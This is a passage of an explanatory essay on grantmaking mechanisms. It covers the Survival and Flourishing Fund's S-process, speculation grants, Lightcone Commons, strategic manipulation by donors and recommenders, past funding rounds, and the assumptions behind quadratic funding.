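The first recommender starts with P, because P's first dollar is worth 10 to that recommender and Q's is worth 6. After 50 turns, P has $50,000 and its next dollar is worth 7.5, still more than Q's, so the recommender's entire budget goes to P. The other three recommenders put everything into Q. P ends up with $50,000 and Q with $150,000.

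If the software instead averaged the four curves and spent the $200,000 according to the average, P's first dollar would be worth only 2.5, since three of the four values are zero. Q's first dollar would be worth 6, and another dollar would still be worth 4.8 after Q had received the whole $200,000, so Q would get everything. P would receive nothing until the total budget passed about $583,000.

The S-process is designed to protect projects like P. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that every recommender is excited to fund, so the resulting grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

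Turn-taking also removes one reason to exaggerate. If a recommender multiplies all their values by ten, the grants stay the same, because the software compares each person's values only with that person's other values. A simple average is much easier to manipulate. In the example, if the first recommender entered 100 for P instead of 10, P's average would rise to 25 and P would get about $154,000 of the $200,000.

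But a recommender can't take money away from a project. The software treats a project that someone thinks is dangerous the same as one they think is useless, so P would still get its $50,000 if the other three recommenders feared it would do harm. They could try to change the first recommender's mind or object in public. SFF marks a grant with an asterisk if a recommender wants to disown it. In 2025 it put two asterisks, meaning at least two objectors, beside a recommendation of $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio.

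SFF once let any recommender keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, though the grant still went ahead. In the 2021 round, the recommenders unanimously gave up this power because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant on the list.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

Turn-taking can leave a project unfunded when everyone likes it but nobody likes it best. Suppose each of the four recommenders has a different favourite project, whose first dollar is worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, and all four value the first dollar to project R at 8. If all these curves fall to zero at $500,000, the next dollar to each favourite is still worth 9 to its supporter after the project has received $50,000. The four recommenders therefore spend their whole budgets on their favourites, and R gets nothing.

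SFF addresses this with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated extra panel member whose curves average everyone else's. In this example, each favourite would have an average value of 2.5 and R would have 8, so a synthetic recommender with $50,000 would give it all to R. SFF weights the average so that every recommender has equal influence, which should stop people from gaining more by entering larger numbers.

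The synthetic recommender dates from 2024 or earlier, since it appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025 it directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from it, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got none of its $1.6 million that way. With about a tenth of the money, the synthetic recommender can fund some popular second choices without changing the basic character of the process.

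### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge, in which the funder promises to match outside donations up to a set amount. The applicant chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. At $2 for each outside dollar, a $100,000 pledge pays out in full once the organisation has raised $50,000 elsewhere. FAR AI chose a rate of $0.25 for its $719,000 pledge, so it needed almost $2.9 million from other donors to collect the full amount.

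SFF wants these pledges to encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. To reflect the outside money, the software raises the value of grants to applicants who accept a pledge. In a simple model, each dollar from the funder brings the project 1 + *c*/*r* dollars in total, where *r* is the matching rate and *c* is the share of the outside money that the project wouldn't have received without the pledge. If all the outside money is new, a funder's dollar brings the project two dollars at a rate of 1 and five at a rate of 0.25. If the other donors would have given anyway, it brings only one.

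SFF's software may calculate the boost differently, but any method has to assume how much of the outside money is really new. That is hard to know, and a wrong guess can move a lot of money towards applicants who chose a low rate. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the recommender suspects that several colleagues left the matching-pledge settings at their defaults, and reports that SFF explained the details only at the very end.

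### Speculation grants

Some projects would run out of money before a round finishes, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets from which they can approve grants at any time. The budgets average about $500,000 and total about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week of the application, but is expected to tell the other speculators.

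The grant works as an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If a speculator gives a project *Y* dollars and the round later recommends *Z*, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, *Z* − *Y*). A project that received $50,000 in advance gets another $30,000 if the round recommends $80,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the project keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

Speculation grants have also become the usual way into a round. Only applicants who have received one are guaranteed consideration, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add other applications, but rarely do, so even applicants who don't need money quickly usually have to convince a speculator. Convincing one of the 40 is enough, so a project can enter a round even if most speculators would reject it, just as the round can fund a project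 that most recommenders would reject.

To decide how much each speculator can spend in future, SFF compares their grants with the opinions of the next round's recommenders. It first measures each grant on a scale where the most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for refilling speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants:

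*S*ᵢ = *B* × *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

Here *S*ᵢ is the amount added to a speculator's budget for grant *i*, *v*ᵢ is the measured value of that grant, *n* is the number of grants, and *B* is the total Tallinn chose.

SFF gives the example of a speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an organisation. The recommenders' curves later imply that the grant was worth $33,000 on this scale. If Tallinn has set *B* at three times the measured value of all the speculation grants, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. If the grant had been worth only $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. None of this money belongs to Alice, who can only recommend how SFF should spend it.

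Because *B* is fixed, a speculator gets less back for a good grant if other speculators have also chosen well. The programme as a whole grows only if *B* is larger than the total the speculators gave away. A speculator who also serves as a recommender can't directly increase their own budget, because SFF removes their curves when it values their grants.

SFF calls these records "impact futures", but the calculation measures the next recommenders' opinion of a project rather than its actual impact. They usually judge the project a few months after the grant, long before most research could show results. A speculator who wants a larger budget should therefore predict what the next recommenders will like. Their preferences aren't easy to exploit, because speculators approve grants before they know who the recommenders will be. Alice can also back a project that the recommenders will probably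 dislike, if she accepts a smaller budget next time.

### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* keeps most of this design but replaces the curves with a ranked funding order. An evaluator, the platform's word for a recommender, might fund project Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar for Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either is only as good as a dollar for Gamma, and so on. Donors can rank evaluators in the same way, rank projects directly, or both. The order can replace each person's curves because turn-taking never uses the absolute size of the curves' values.

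The larger change is in how people share costs. Under turn-taking, whoever ranks a project highest starts paying for it first. On Lightcone Commons, everyone who would fund a project up to a given level shares the cost up to that level in proportion to their total budgets, even if some ranked it lower than others.

If one donor has a budget of $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $3 million and would give up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets. The first donor pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $125,000. If their maximum amounts were swapped, each would pay $75,000.

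Either way, both donors spend less on the project than they were willing to, and they can put the savings toward the next projects on their lists. Some of those projects will also have other supporters, which leads to more sharing. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from the same team, handled this with repeated refunds. If four evaluators each gave $1,000 to the same project and their gifts overlapped, the software returned $750 to each of them. They spent the refunds on their next choices, and the process repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

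In the example with projects P and Q, this rule gives the same result as turn-taking. Only one recommender wants P, so that person pays for it alone, and the other three share the cost of Q.

Habryka has also dropped several of SFF's features. Applicants don't need an advance grant before a round can consider them on equal terms, and there are no separate tracks or required meetings. Matching pledges get no automatic boost, and evaluators decide how much the outside money matters. Donors can still give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into their budget. Lightcone Commons also encourages donors to raise the budgets of people whose grants prove popular and to refund part of a grant if the round nearly funded the project, but it has no fixed formula like the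 one that refilled Alice's budget.

A Lightcone Commons round ends only when every donor has approved their final list of grants. If one donor changes their budget or order, all the others can respond. If donors keep making changes in response to each other without settling, Habryka plans to arrange a compromise or remove a donor from the round, but he expects this to be necessary very rarely.

### How people can misuse the rules

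Applicants can often get more money by asking for more. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a project at 10 and stops funding it when the next dollar is worth only 6, because a dollar to another project is then worth as much. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *L* dollars, the project gets *L*(1 − 6/10), or 40% of *L*. A larger request therefore increases the grant if it leads the recommender to set a higher *L*.

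| Last useful dollar | Grant |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | $80,000 |
| $400,000 | $160,000 |
| $1 million | $400,000 |

An applicant therefore doubles its grant if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, even if its plans for the first $200,000 haven't changed. The longer line falls more slowly, so it gives a higher value to every dollar after the first. A recommender who notices this can bend the curve to produce a sensible grant. But that means choosing the grant size before drawing the curve, when the curves are supposed to help people decide how large a grant should be.

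Recommenders can also give the software misleading values without meaning to. Suppose a recommender thinks one project's first dollar would do ten times as much good as another's, and the value of each further dollar to the better project falls in a straight line to zero. The recommender should then fund only the better project until it has 90% of the money it can usefully spend. If that seems too extreme and the recommender enters 10 and 8 instead of 10 and 1, the weaker project starts getting money once the better one has 20%. In the 2021 round, nobody entered values that differed by close to a factor of ten, though the real differences between projects may well have been that large.

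*SFF is very suboptimal* describes another case, in which one experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the writer disagreed, the recommender changed some of the curves to give value to money beyond that point. A participant who may have been that recommender replied that the original limit made more sense in context.

Deliberate gaming usually depends on getting someone else to pay for a project you both like. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $50,000 each. Both think project R is the best and can use exactly $50,000. Ana's second choice is S and Ben's is T. If both are honest, they split the cost of R and each has $25,000 left for their second choice. The table shows what happens if Ana isn't honest.

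| What Ana enters | Turn-taking | Bill-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Her real views | R $50,000, S $25,000, T $25,000 | R $50,000, S $25,000, T $25,000 |
| The first $25,000 for S ranks above R | R $50,000, S $37,500, T $12,500 | R $50,000, S $25,000, T $25,000 |
| R is worthless | R $50,000, S $50,000, T nothing | R $50,000, S $50,000, T nothing |

With bill-splitting, Ana therefore gains nothing by ranking R lower than she really would, because she still pays half of its cost as long as she says she would fund it. But she can move $25,000 from Ben's second choice to her own by denying any interest in R.

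In a simpler setting, where each person either approves of a project or doesn't, economists have proved that no rule for dividing a budget can be efficient, meet a basic standard of fairness and make lying useless all at once. So even if someone can game the S-process, that doesn't show its designers overlooked an obviously better rule. The important questions are how much people gain from gaming it and how often they try.

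Ana's plan is also risky, because the final budgets aren't settled when she draws her curves. If Ben ended up with only $20,000, R, the project she likes best, would get $20,000 instead of $50,000. Recommenders also hope for large budgets and invitations to future rounds, and they could lose both if they got a reputation for manipulation. In the 2021 round they seem to have mostly entered what they believed, although by the last meeting they could see roughly how each change would affect the grants.

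The designers argue that honest play works well enough and that, as Mowshowitz expects, the other participants will notice most gaming. Lightcone Commons makes gaming easier to notice by showing every evaluator's funding order to all donors and other evaluators by default. However, evaluators don't have to explain their order or discuss it with anyone, and a dishonest low ranking looks just like an honest one.

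*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises a different worry, that recommenders will tell donors what they want to hear because they are competing for the donors' money. Habryka replies that evaluators with different views of the world criticise each other's work, whereas foundation staff tend to present a united front. Such criticism should help when someone makes a weak case for a bad project. It would do less to expose Ana, who could say nothing about R and let Ben argue for it.

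## How well has the S-process worked?

Between 2019 and 2025, SFF ran twelve S-process rounds, which directed about $146 million in all. SFF publishes how much each recipient gets. Those sums show how willing Jaan Tallinn has been to act on recommenders' advice and how much a group's grant depends on who is on the panel, but they don't measure what the grants achieved. Several recommenders have also described what the work is like, some very critically.

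### Twelve rounds

| Year | Rounds | SFF's estimate in advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $1–2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | 2 | $3.3–4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | 2 | $17–22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | 2 | $13–18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | 2 | $19–31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | 2 | $6–19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | 1 | $10–20M | $34.9M |

The figures up to 2024 are sums of the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to count. The 2025 total is slightly higher than the $34.33 million recommended in that round, because some applicants had already received more in speculation grants than the amount recommended for them.

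SFF gave away at least as much as it estimated in every round, and more in most. In the first half of 2023, it expected to give away $10 million and gave away $21 million. Tallinn settles the budget only after seeing what the recommenders want to fund, so this is some evidence that he keeps finding more worth funding than he expected. It could also mean that SFF prefers cautious estimates. Either way, the estimates don't help applicants plan much.

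### Who directed the money in 2025

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Estimate | Total | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none | $3.58M | none |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender directed almost eight times as much money as a Fairness Track recommender, though Tallinn did not necessarily think the Freedom Track recommenders' judgment was eight times as good.

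The tracks were a poor guide to what their recommenders would fund. Applications flagged for the Freedom Track received $11.8 million from all sources, so the track's recommenders must have sent at least $2.2 million to projects not flagged for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges that recommenders funded projects outside their own tracks so often that the tracks became less meaningful.

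The Freedom Track supplied $1.561 million of the $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). FAR AI got most of its money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and only $73,000 from the Main and Freedom Tracks combined. MIRI had a few very keen supporters, while FAR AI seems to have had many people who thought it fairly good.

These splits can't be read as votes, though, because recommenders take turns. Some of those on the Main Track might have funded more of MIRI's grant if the Freedom Track had not funded it first.

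With that caution, the 2025 results look like what the designers wanted. About a third of the grants came entirely from one track, and about half got at least 90% of their money from one track. The Synthetic Mean Recommender was the largest contributor to only five grants. Half of the grants were below about $240,000, and a few went to research led by a single named person, including John Wentworth ($258,000), David Lorell ($230,000) and James Payor ($202,000). All three work on alignment theory, which few people can judge, so it matters that a recommender could back them without persuading the whole panel.

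A group that relies on a few enthusiasts risks a sharp change in income when the enthusiasts or their budgets change. The table compares the amounts recommended for six groups in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
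| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |

These are some of the largest changes, and the 2025 round gave away about 80% more in total. Groups also ask for different amounts as their plans change. But a fall of three-quarters is striking when the total grew that much, and the change of panel is one likely reason. None of the Main Track recommenders the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2024 was among those it named in 2025. On the Freedom Track, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz served in both years, but the track's share of the money rose from 17% to 41%. The fund tells applicants that a later round will probably have different recommenders with different opinions.

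### Two tests on defensive tools

SecureDNA's grant grew almost twelvefold, and nearly all of the 2025 money came from the Main Track. SecureBio, the charity that receives grants on SecureDNA's behalf, got another $754,000 for its own work. Together they received about 90% of the $2.5 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes to biosecurity. The S-process can evidently make large grants for a tool that people already use.

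It's less clear why the grant grew so much, because SFF lists its purpose only as general support. SecureDNA may have shown that more companies were using its screening, asked for more money, or met a more sympathetic panel. A funder could promise SecureDNA more money if it checked more orders, but recommenders can't include such a condition in their curves.

SFF also ran a separate round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). These are additions to AI chips that could enforce agreed limits on how the owner uses them and prove to outsiders that the owner is complying. Two governments that didn't trust each other could use flexHEGs to check compliance with a treaty on AI training without seeing each other's models. SFF expected to give $1–4 million and gave $4.1 million.

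FlexHEGs couldn't yet be deployed, and SFF asked for proposals to develop the technology further. The round therefore tested whether a funder could choose a defensive technology and find people to develop it. Applicants submitted enough good proposals to use up the budget. A harder test is whether any of the projects produces a device that chipmakers will install and that a determined owner can't disable.

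### What recommenders thought of it

Mowshowitz first served in the second round of 2021, which gave away $9.6 million. He concluded that the process favoured applicants whose work was easy to explain and who were already well connected. A shortage of time could explain this. SFF tells recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, which leaves little time to understand a stranger's unusual idea, while a group they have followed for years needs much less study.

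The 2025 grants don't show whether this bias remains. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped to develop the S-process software, and $1.6 million for MIRI, two of whose leaders were recommenders. Both are prominent in the field and might have received as much from a panel with no ties to them. Testing for bias would require comparing them with equally promising applicants who lacked such connections, and a list of successful applicants isn't enough for that.

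Zach Stein-Perlman, a first-time recommender on the Main Track in 2026, wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* in July, shortly before the round ended. He liked the basic idea of the S-process but thought SFF carried it out badly. The required tasks took far more than 30 hours. For one of them, SFF gave recommenders an hour to look at the top of each of 150–200 applications and score it, or about 20 seconds per application. Even if they had spent all 30 hours on the 50 applications they had to form an opinion on, they would have had 36 minutes for each and no time for meetings or drawing curves.

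Stein-Perlman believes he didn't read any application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also complained that the software lost people's notes, that some colleagues had little experience of grantmaking, and that some curves clearly didn't match the views of the people who drew them. He predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall.

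Another recommender from the round endorsed the whole critique in the comments. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific complaints, though his overall view of SFF remains positive. He has always spent more than the suggested 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and said that nobody could keep 200 applications in mind at once. He knew the process well and had evaluated many of the applicants before, but still felt short of time, so better training for newcomers won't be enough to fix the problem.

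The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, replied with several corrections. Stein-Perlman had blamed AI for the applications' confusing short names, but staff had written them. The bug that made it impossible to finish the scoring task affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. SFC's log of Stein-Perlman's edits showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost some text. Applicants didn't have to fill in a separate form for a speculation grant, and could skip the question about why they needed money quickly.

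These corrections make SFF look less careless, but they do little to answer the complaint about workload. SFC confirmed that it still asked every recommender to skim every application, though there were far more of them than the year before. Its leader also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals that compete for recommenders' attention. One commenter who was used to applications of over 100 pages for American government health research found SFF's form fairly easy, but noticed many near-duplicate questions.

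Stein-Perlman was less critical of the grants than of the process. He guessed that SFF's choices probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. He based this guess on past rounds and on how the process works, because Tallinn had not yet chosen the 2026 grants.

One of his reasons was that recommenders paid too little attention to what other funders would do. Suppose a group needs $1 million and Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, is willing to provide all of it. If SFF gives the group $300,000, the group may still end up with $1 million, leaving Good Ventures with $300,000 more to spend elsewhere. Stein-Perlman says Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to leave such groups to it and support good projects it won't fund. A recommender who doesn't know this will overestimate how much the grant helps the group.

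### Speed and running costs

Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. Stein-Perlman pointed out that facts and plans change in five months, and that some projects can't start until they have at least a year of funding. Speculation grants help some of these applicants. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. In 2025, they had paid out $6.15 million of the round's total before SFF announced that total.

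Faster grants get less scrutiny, and speculators sometimes give more than the panel would. In 2024 they gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000, and the panel later recommended $53,000. In 2025 they gave it $235,000, and the panel recommended $85,000. But across the whole 2025 round, such differences totaled only $590,000, about 8% of what speculators had awarded to successful applicants.

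SFF's process seems to take very little of recommenders' time for the amount of money it moves. If the twelve recommenders in 2025 had each kept to 30 hours, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour. At three times as many hours, the figure would still be over $30,000. But SFF may be investing too little in the process. If better software and more preparation raised the value of a $34 million round by even 5%, the gain would be $1.7 million a year. In 2024, SFC was offering $250,000 to $350,000 a year for an engineer to improve the software.

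### A foundation or an S-process?

In July 2026, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compared the method with giving through a foundation. One advantage of a foundation is that it can steer grantees, for example by offering $500,000 on condition that a group drops a risky project. The group knows that the same foundation will decide on its renewal. It may ignore an S-process recommender's wishes because it can't tell whether that person will have any money to direct next year. Having less influence over grantees is a disadvantage only if the funder's advice is good. A grantee that can safely ignore one recommender is also less likely to become the kind of subcontractor that Coefficient's chief executive worries about.

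A foundation's staff can also discuss a sensitive fact about an applicant privately among a few colleagues, and sometimes make a grant without announcing it. An S-process depends on evaluators reading and criticising each other's views, which is harder if one of them can't reveal the main reason for a low ranking.

The essay claimed that SFF has no institutional memory because it forms a new panel each year. SFC called this an overstatement, since some recommenders return and its paid staff and the speculators stay from year to year. But a program officer can offer a different kind of continuity by following a grantee for five years. Habryka thinks an S-process could preserve institutional knowledge much better than Coefficient does, but concedes that this is "pretty unproven".

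Active search is probably the foundation's biggest advantage. Unlike a program officer, a recommender who serves for a few months and then returns to another job can't promise a founder anything. One commenter who had tried active grantmaking in reproductive genetics found that each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months. That work could easily be wasted without a donor who had agreed to spend a certain amount on the field.

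The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to make up for this outside its ordinary rounds. The flexHEG round let Tallinn choose a field in advance, and in 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. Speculators can look for founders too, though participants in the same discussion pointed out that speculators' budgets are small for biology projects that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

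The case for the S-process is that it lets a donor hear disagreement without handing over much power. Even Stein-Perlman thinks SFF keeps its grants responsive to its funder. The drawback is that even the recommenders have little idea how much a given applicant will get, because Tallinn doesn't settle the total or each recommender's share until the end.

Stein-Perlman's essay is evidence of openness. One commenter couldn't recall any other case of a foundation's own grantmaker publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job. However, the other recommender who endorsed the critique was holding off on writing about a more serious concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

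### The first round of Lightcone Commons

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* blames most of SFF's problems on poor execution rather than on the S-process itself. Lightcone Commons is the first real test of that view, because Habryka kept the basic idea and rebuilt much of the rest.

The most important change for the workload is that evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, as Mowshowitz planned to do from the start. The risk is that nobody will look closely at an application that falls between the evaluators' interests. SFF, by contrast, has at least tried to have one recommender investigate each project. Lightcone's staff also give every application several ratings of one to five stars before evaluators see it. That saves time, but if busy evaluators start with the highest-rated applications, a few employees could have a lot of influence over the grants without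 directing any money themselves.

The platform doesn't reduce evaluators' total work. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each round. With four rounds a year, that comes to at least 120 hours in the first year, four times what SFF tells its recommenders to expect. But evaluators can build on their earlier rankings and, from the second round, read earlier comments on the same applicants, which should create some of the institutional memory that SFF lacks.

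Evaluators who had agreed to join the first round included Mowshowitz, Habryka, MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman, and Caleb Parikh, who runs both the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. They are not a random sample of people who think about AI, and most already knew one another's work. But any donor can bring in their own evaluator, which gives outsiders a way in that SFF doesn't offer.

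At the launch, Habryka listed tentative commitments of about $24 million and expected the round to give away $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million, with more to follow if the round went well. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, the Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund offered about $2 million each, and two individuals offered about $300,000 in total. On these figures, Tallinn would supply about 40% of the money, compared with all of the money in SFF's 2025 round. Together, he and Moskovitz would still supply more than 60%.

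Lightcone Commons' first round was faster than SFF's. Applications closed on 23 August, and the evaluators and funders had decided on the grants by November, according to its own *The commons without the tragedy*. Habryka had aimed for 23 October. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks, and expects Lightcone Commons to become the fastest funder of its size.

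Donors pay for this through the platform's fees, which add 5% to their grants. On a $20 million round, the platform would get $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000, unless large donors negotiated a discount. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000. This gives evaluators a good reason to do the work properly, but also a reason to encourage spending, because they earn nothing if they persuade a donor to keep the money for a better opportunity.

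Anyone can add a special theme without a separate panel. Ought, a nonprofit that develops ways to use AI for better reasoning, sponsors an Epistemics Fund with its own way to apply through the platform. As Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains, those applications also enter the standard round, so an applicant who appeals to the sponsor's theme can still win support from others.

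## How does quadratic funding work, and what does its proof assume?

In an S-process, a few people think hard about many projects, whereas quadratic funding relies on small gifts from many people and a matching formula. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed this formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* and proved that, under certain assumptions, it gives every public good the right amount of money. Few other matching schemes have any theory behind them. New York City, for example, was matching small gifts to political candidates at six to one, and Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl considered such ratios largely arbitrary.

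### The formula

If donor *i* gives *c*ᵢ to a project, the project receives

*F* = (Σ√*c*ᵢ)²

Quadratic funding calculates a project's total funding by taking the square root of each gift, adding up the roots and squaring the sum. That total includes the donors' own gifts, and the sponsor pays the rest. The table shows the results for three projects that each collect $100 from donors.

| Donors | Calculation | Project receives | Sponsor pays | Sponsor pays from a $5,000 pool |
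|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gives $100 | 10² | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Four give $25 each | (4 × 5)² | $400 | $300 | $147 |
| A hundred give $1 each | (100 × 1)² | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,853 |

The last column is closer to how real rounds work. Under the formula, the sponsor's subsidies total $10,200, but the pool holds only $5,000, so each project gets about 49% of its full subsidy.

The subsidy also equals the sum of 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) over all pairs of donors, where *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the amounts the two donors give, so a lone donor attracts no subsidy. Four donors who give $25 each form six pairs worth $50 each, for a subsidy of $300. A hundred donors who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs worth $2 each, for a subsidy of $9,900.

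### Why the gifts lead to the right amount

Suppose donors care only about their own benefit, so that each one tries to make *V*ᵢ(*F*) − *c*ᵢ as large as possible, where *V*ᵢ(*F*) is what the project is worth to that person in dollars. A donor's next dollar raises the project's funding by Σ√*c*ⱼ/√*c*ᵢ dollars. For one of a hundred equal donors, that is $100. The donor keeps giving until the extra funding is worth only the dollar it costs, which happens when

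*V*ᵢ′(*F*) = √*c*ᵢ/Σ√*c*ⱼ

The right-hand side is this donor's share of the sum of the square roots. All donors' shares add up to one, so the marginal values *V*ᵢ′(*F*) also add up to one, which is the condition for the efficient amount of a public good.

For example, suppose a project is worth 2√*F* dollars to each of a hundred people. The next dollar is worth 1/√*F* to each of them and 100/√*F* to the group, so the efficient amount is $10,000. Without matching, people would stop giving once the project had $1. With quadratic funding each person gives $1 and the sponsor adds $9,900. The sponsor doesn't need to know what the project is worth to anybody.

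### What donors have to know

Buterin and colleagues assume that donors know their own and one another's preferences, though they thought their results did not rely heavily on this. But Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, showed that if donors are unsure what a project is worth to other people, the formula gives the efficient amount only under "knife-edge conditions".

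However, a donor's best gift usually depends on what others give. Suppose that when a project has $*F* in total funding, the next dollar is worth $100/*F* to each supporter. With 100 supporters, the efficient total is $10,000, or $1 from each before matching. With 400, it is $40,000, or 25 cents from each. If supporters think 100 and 400 are equally likely, each will give 62.5 cents. The project then gets $6,250 if there are 100 supporters, which is too little, and $100,000 if there are 400, which is far too much.

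The earlier example, where the project was worth 2√*F* to each person, is one of the exceptions, because each person's best gift is $1 whatever the others give.

Even a donor who knew everyone's preferences would find the calculation hard. In *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (2023), Freitas uses the example of a thousand people who each give $1, which produces $1 million in total funding. If one of them gives $2 instead, the total rises by more than $800. Freitas expects most people to ignore such calculations, give what they would have given anyway and hope for a good match. A website that shows the current match helps, but the match changes as other people give.

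The proof also assumes that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. This assumption fails for a project that can do nothing until it can afford a whole team, so nobody wants to give unless they expect others to give too. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors make pledges that they can withdraw if the project doesn't reach its target.

### What a fixed pool does

The sponsor's bill grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. If ten thousand people gave $1 each to one project, the sponsor would owe almost $100 million. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) concludes that real matching pools will usually be too small, so sponsors will have to scale down the subsidies as in the table.

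Let α be the share of the full subsidies that the pool can cover. Donors give less when they expect a smaller match. Buterin and colleagues calculate that, with many donors, giving stops when another dollar for the project would still be worth about 1/α dollars to the group. When α is 49%, that dollar would be worth about $2. They consider this acceptable because the shortfall is roughly the same for every project, so the pool is still divided in about the right proportions.

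But the approximation works only if the number of donors is large compared with 1/α. If the donors in the table had chosen their gifts expecting the pool to cover 49% of the subsidies, the next dollar would be worth $1.00 to supporters of the first project, $1.62 to supporters of the second and $2.02 to supporters of the third. If they had expected it to cover only 1%, the figures would be $1.00, $3.88 and about $50. The sponsor would do more good by moving money to the third project, which has a hundred supporters. Pasquini likewise finds that the differences between projects grow as the pool shrinks relative to the subsidies it is meant to cover.

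In practice, the sponsor sets α at the end of the round to use up the pool, so every gift to one project reduces the match for all the others. Freitas points out that this is a different mechanism, which the original proof doesn't cover.

*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini 2022) proposes a version in which projects share only the pool and the sponsor keeps the donors' gifts for the next round. Donors in effect pay to steer the sponsor's money. Pasquini argues that this makes the next dollar equally valuable in every project, as long as donors have full information. But the derivation assumes that everyone gives to every project, while in this version it makes sense to give only to projects you value more than the average, which can't be all of them. Equal value across projects is therefore a tendency at best, and donors can no longer be sure that their own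 dollar will reach the project they chose.

When a hundred donors give equal amounts and receive the full match, the sponsor supplies 99% of the money. Freitas therefore sees quadratic funding as a way to find out what people want rather than a way to raise money. The proof also assumes that the sponsor's dollar would do only a dollar's worth of good elsewhere. A foundation whose program officers could do $5 worth of good with each dollar should give much less than the formula prescribes.

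### Donors who care about other people

The proof assumes that donors are selfish and isolated, which is odd for people who give to charity. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that if even one donor cares about another person who benefits, the formula gives the project too much money.

Donors who care about each other's benefit can cause a project to be heavily overfunded, because the formula already makes up for donors considering only their own benefit. Suppose each of the hundred people for whom a project is worth 2√*F* also values every other person's benefit at 1% of their own. Each then gives $3.96 instead of $1, and the project gets about $39,600, almost four times the efficient amount.

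With a fixed pool, this excess comes out of other projects' funding. Miller and colleagues imagine one project that benefits two people and another that benefits only one. If enough outsiders sympathise with the one person and give on that person's behalf, nearly the whole pool goes to that person's project, although the other would do more good. Projects can therefore gain by winning sympathy instead of improving their work. Most donors to AI safety presumably hope to protect other people as well as themselves, so they differ greatly from the donors the proof assumes.

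### False accounts and collusion

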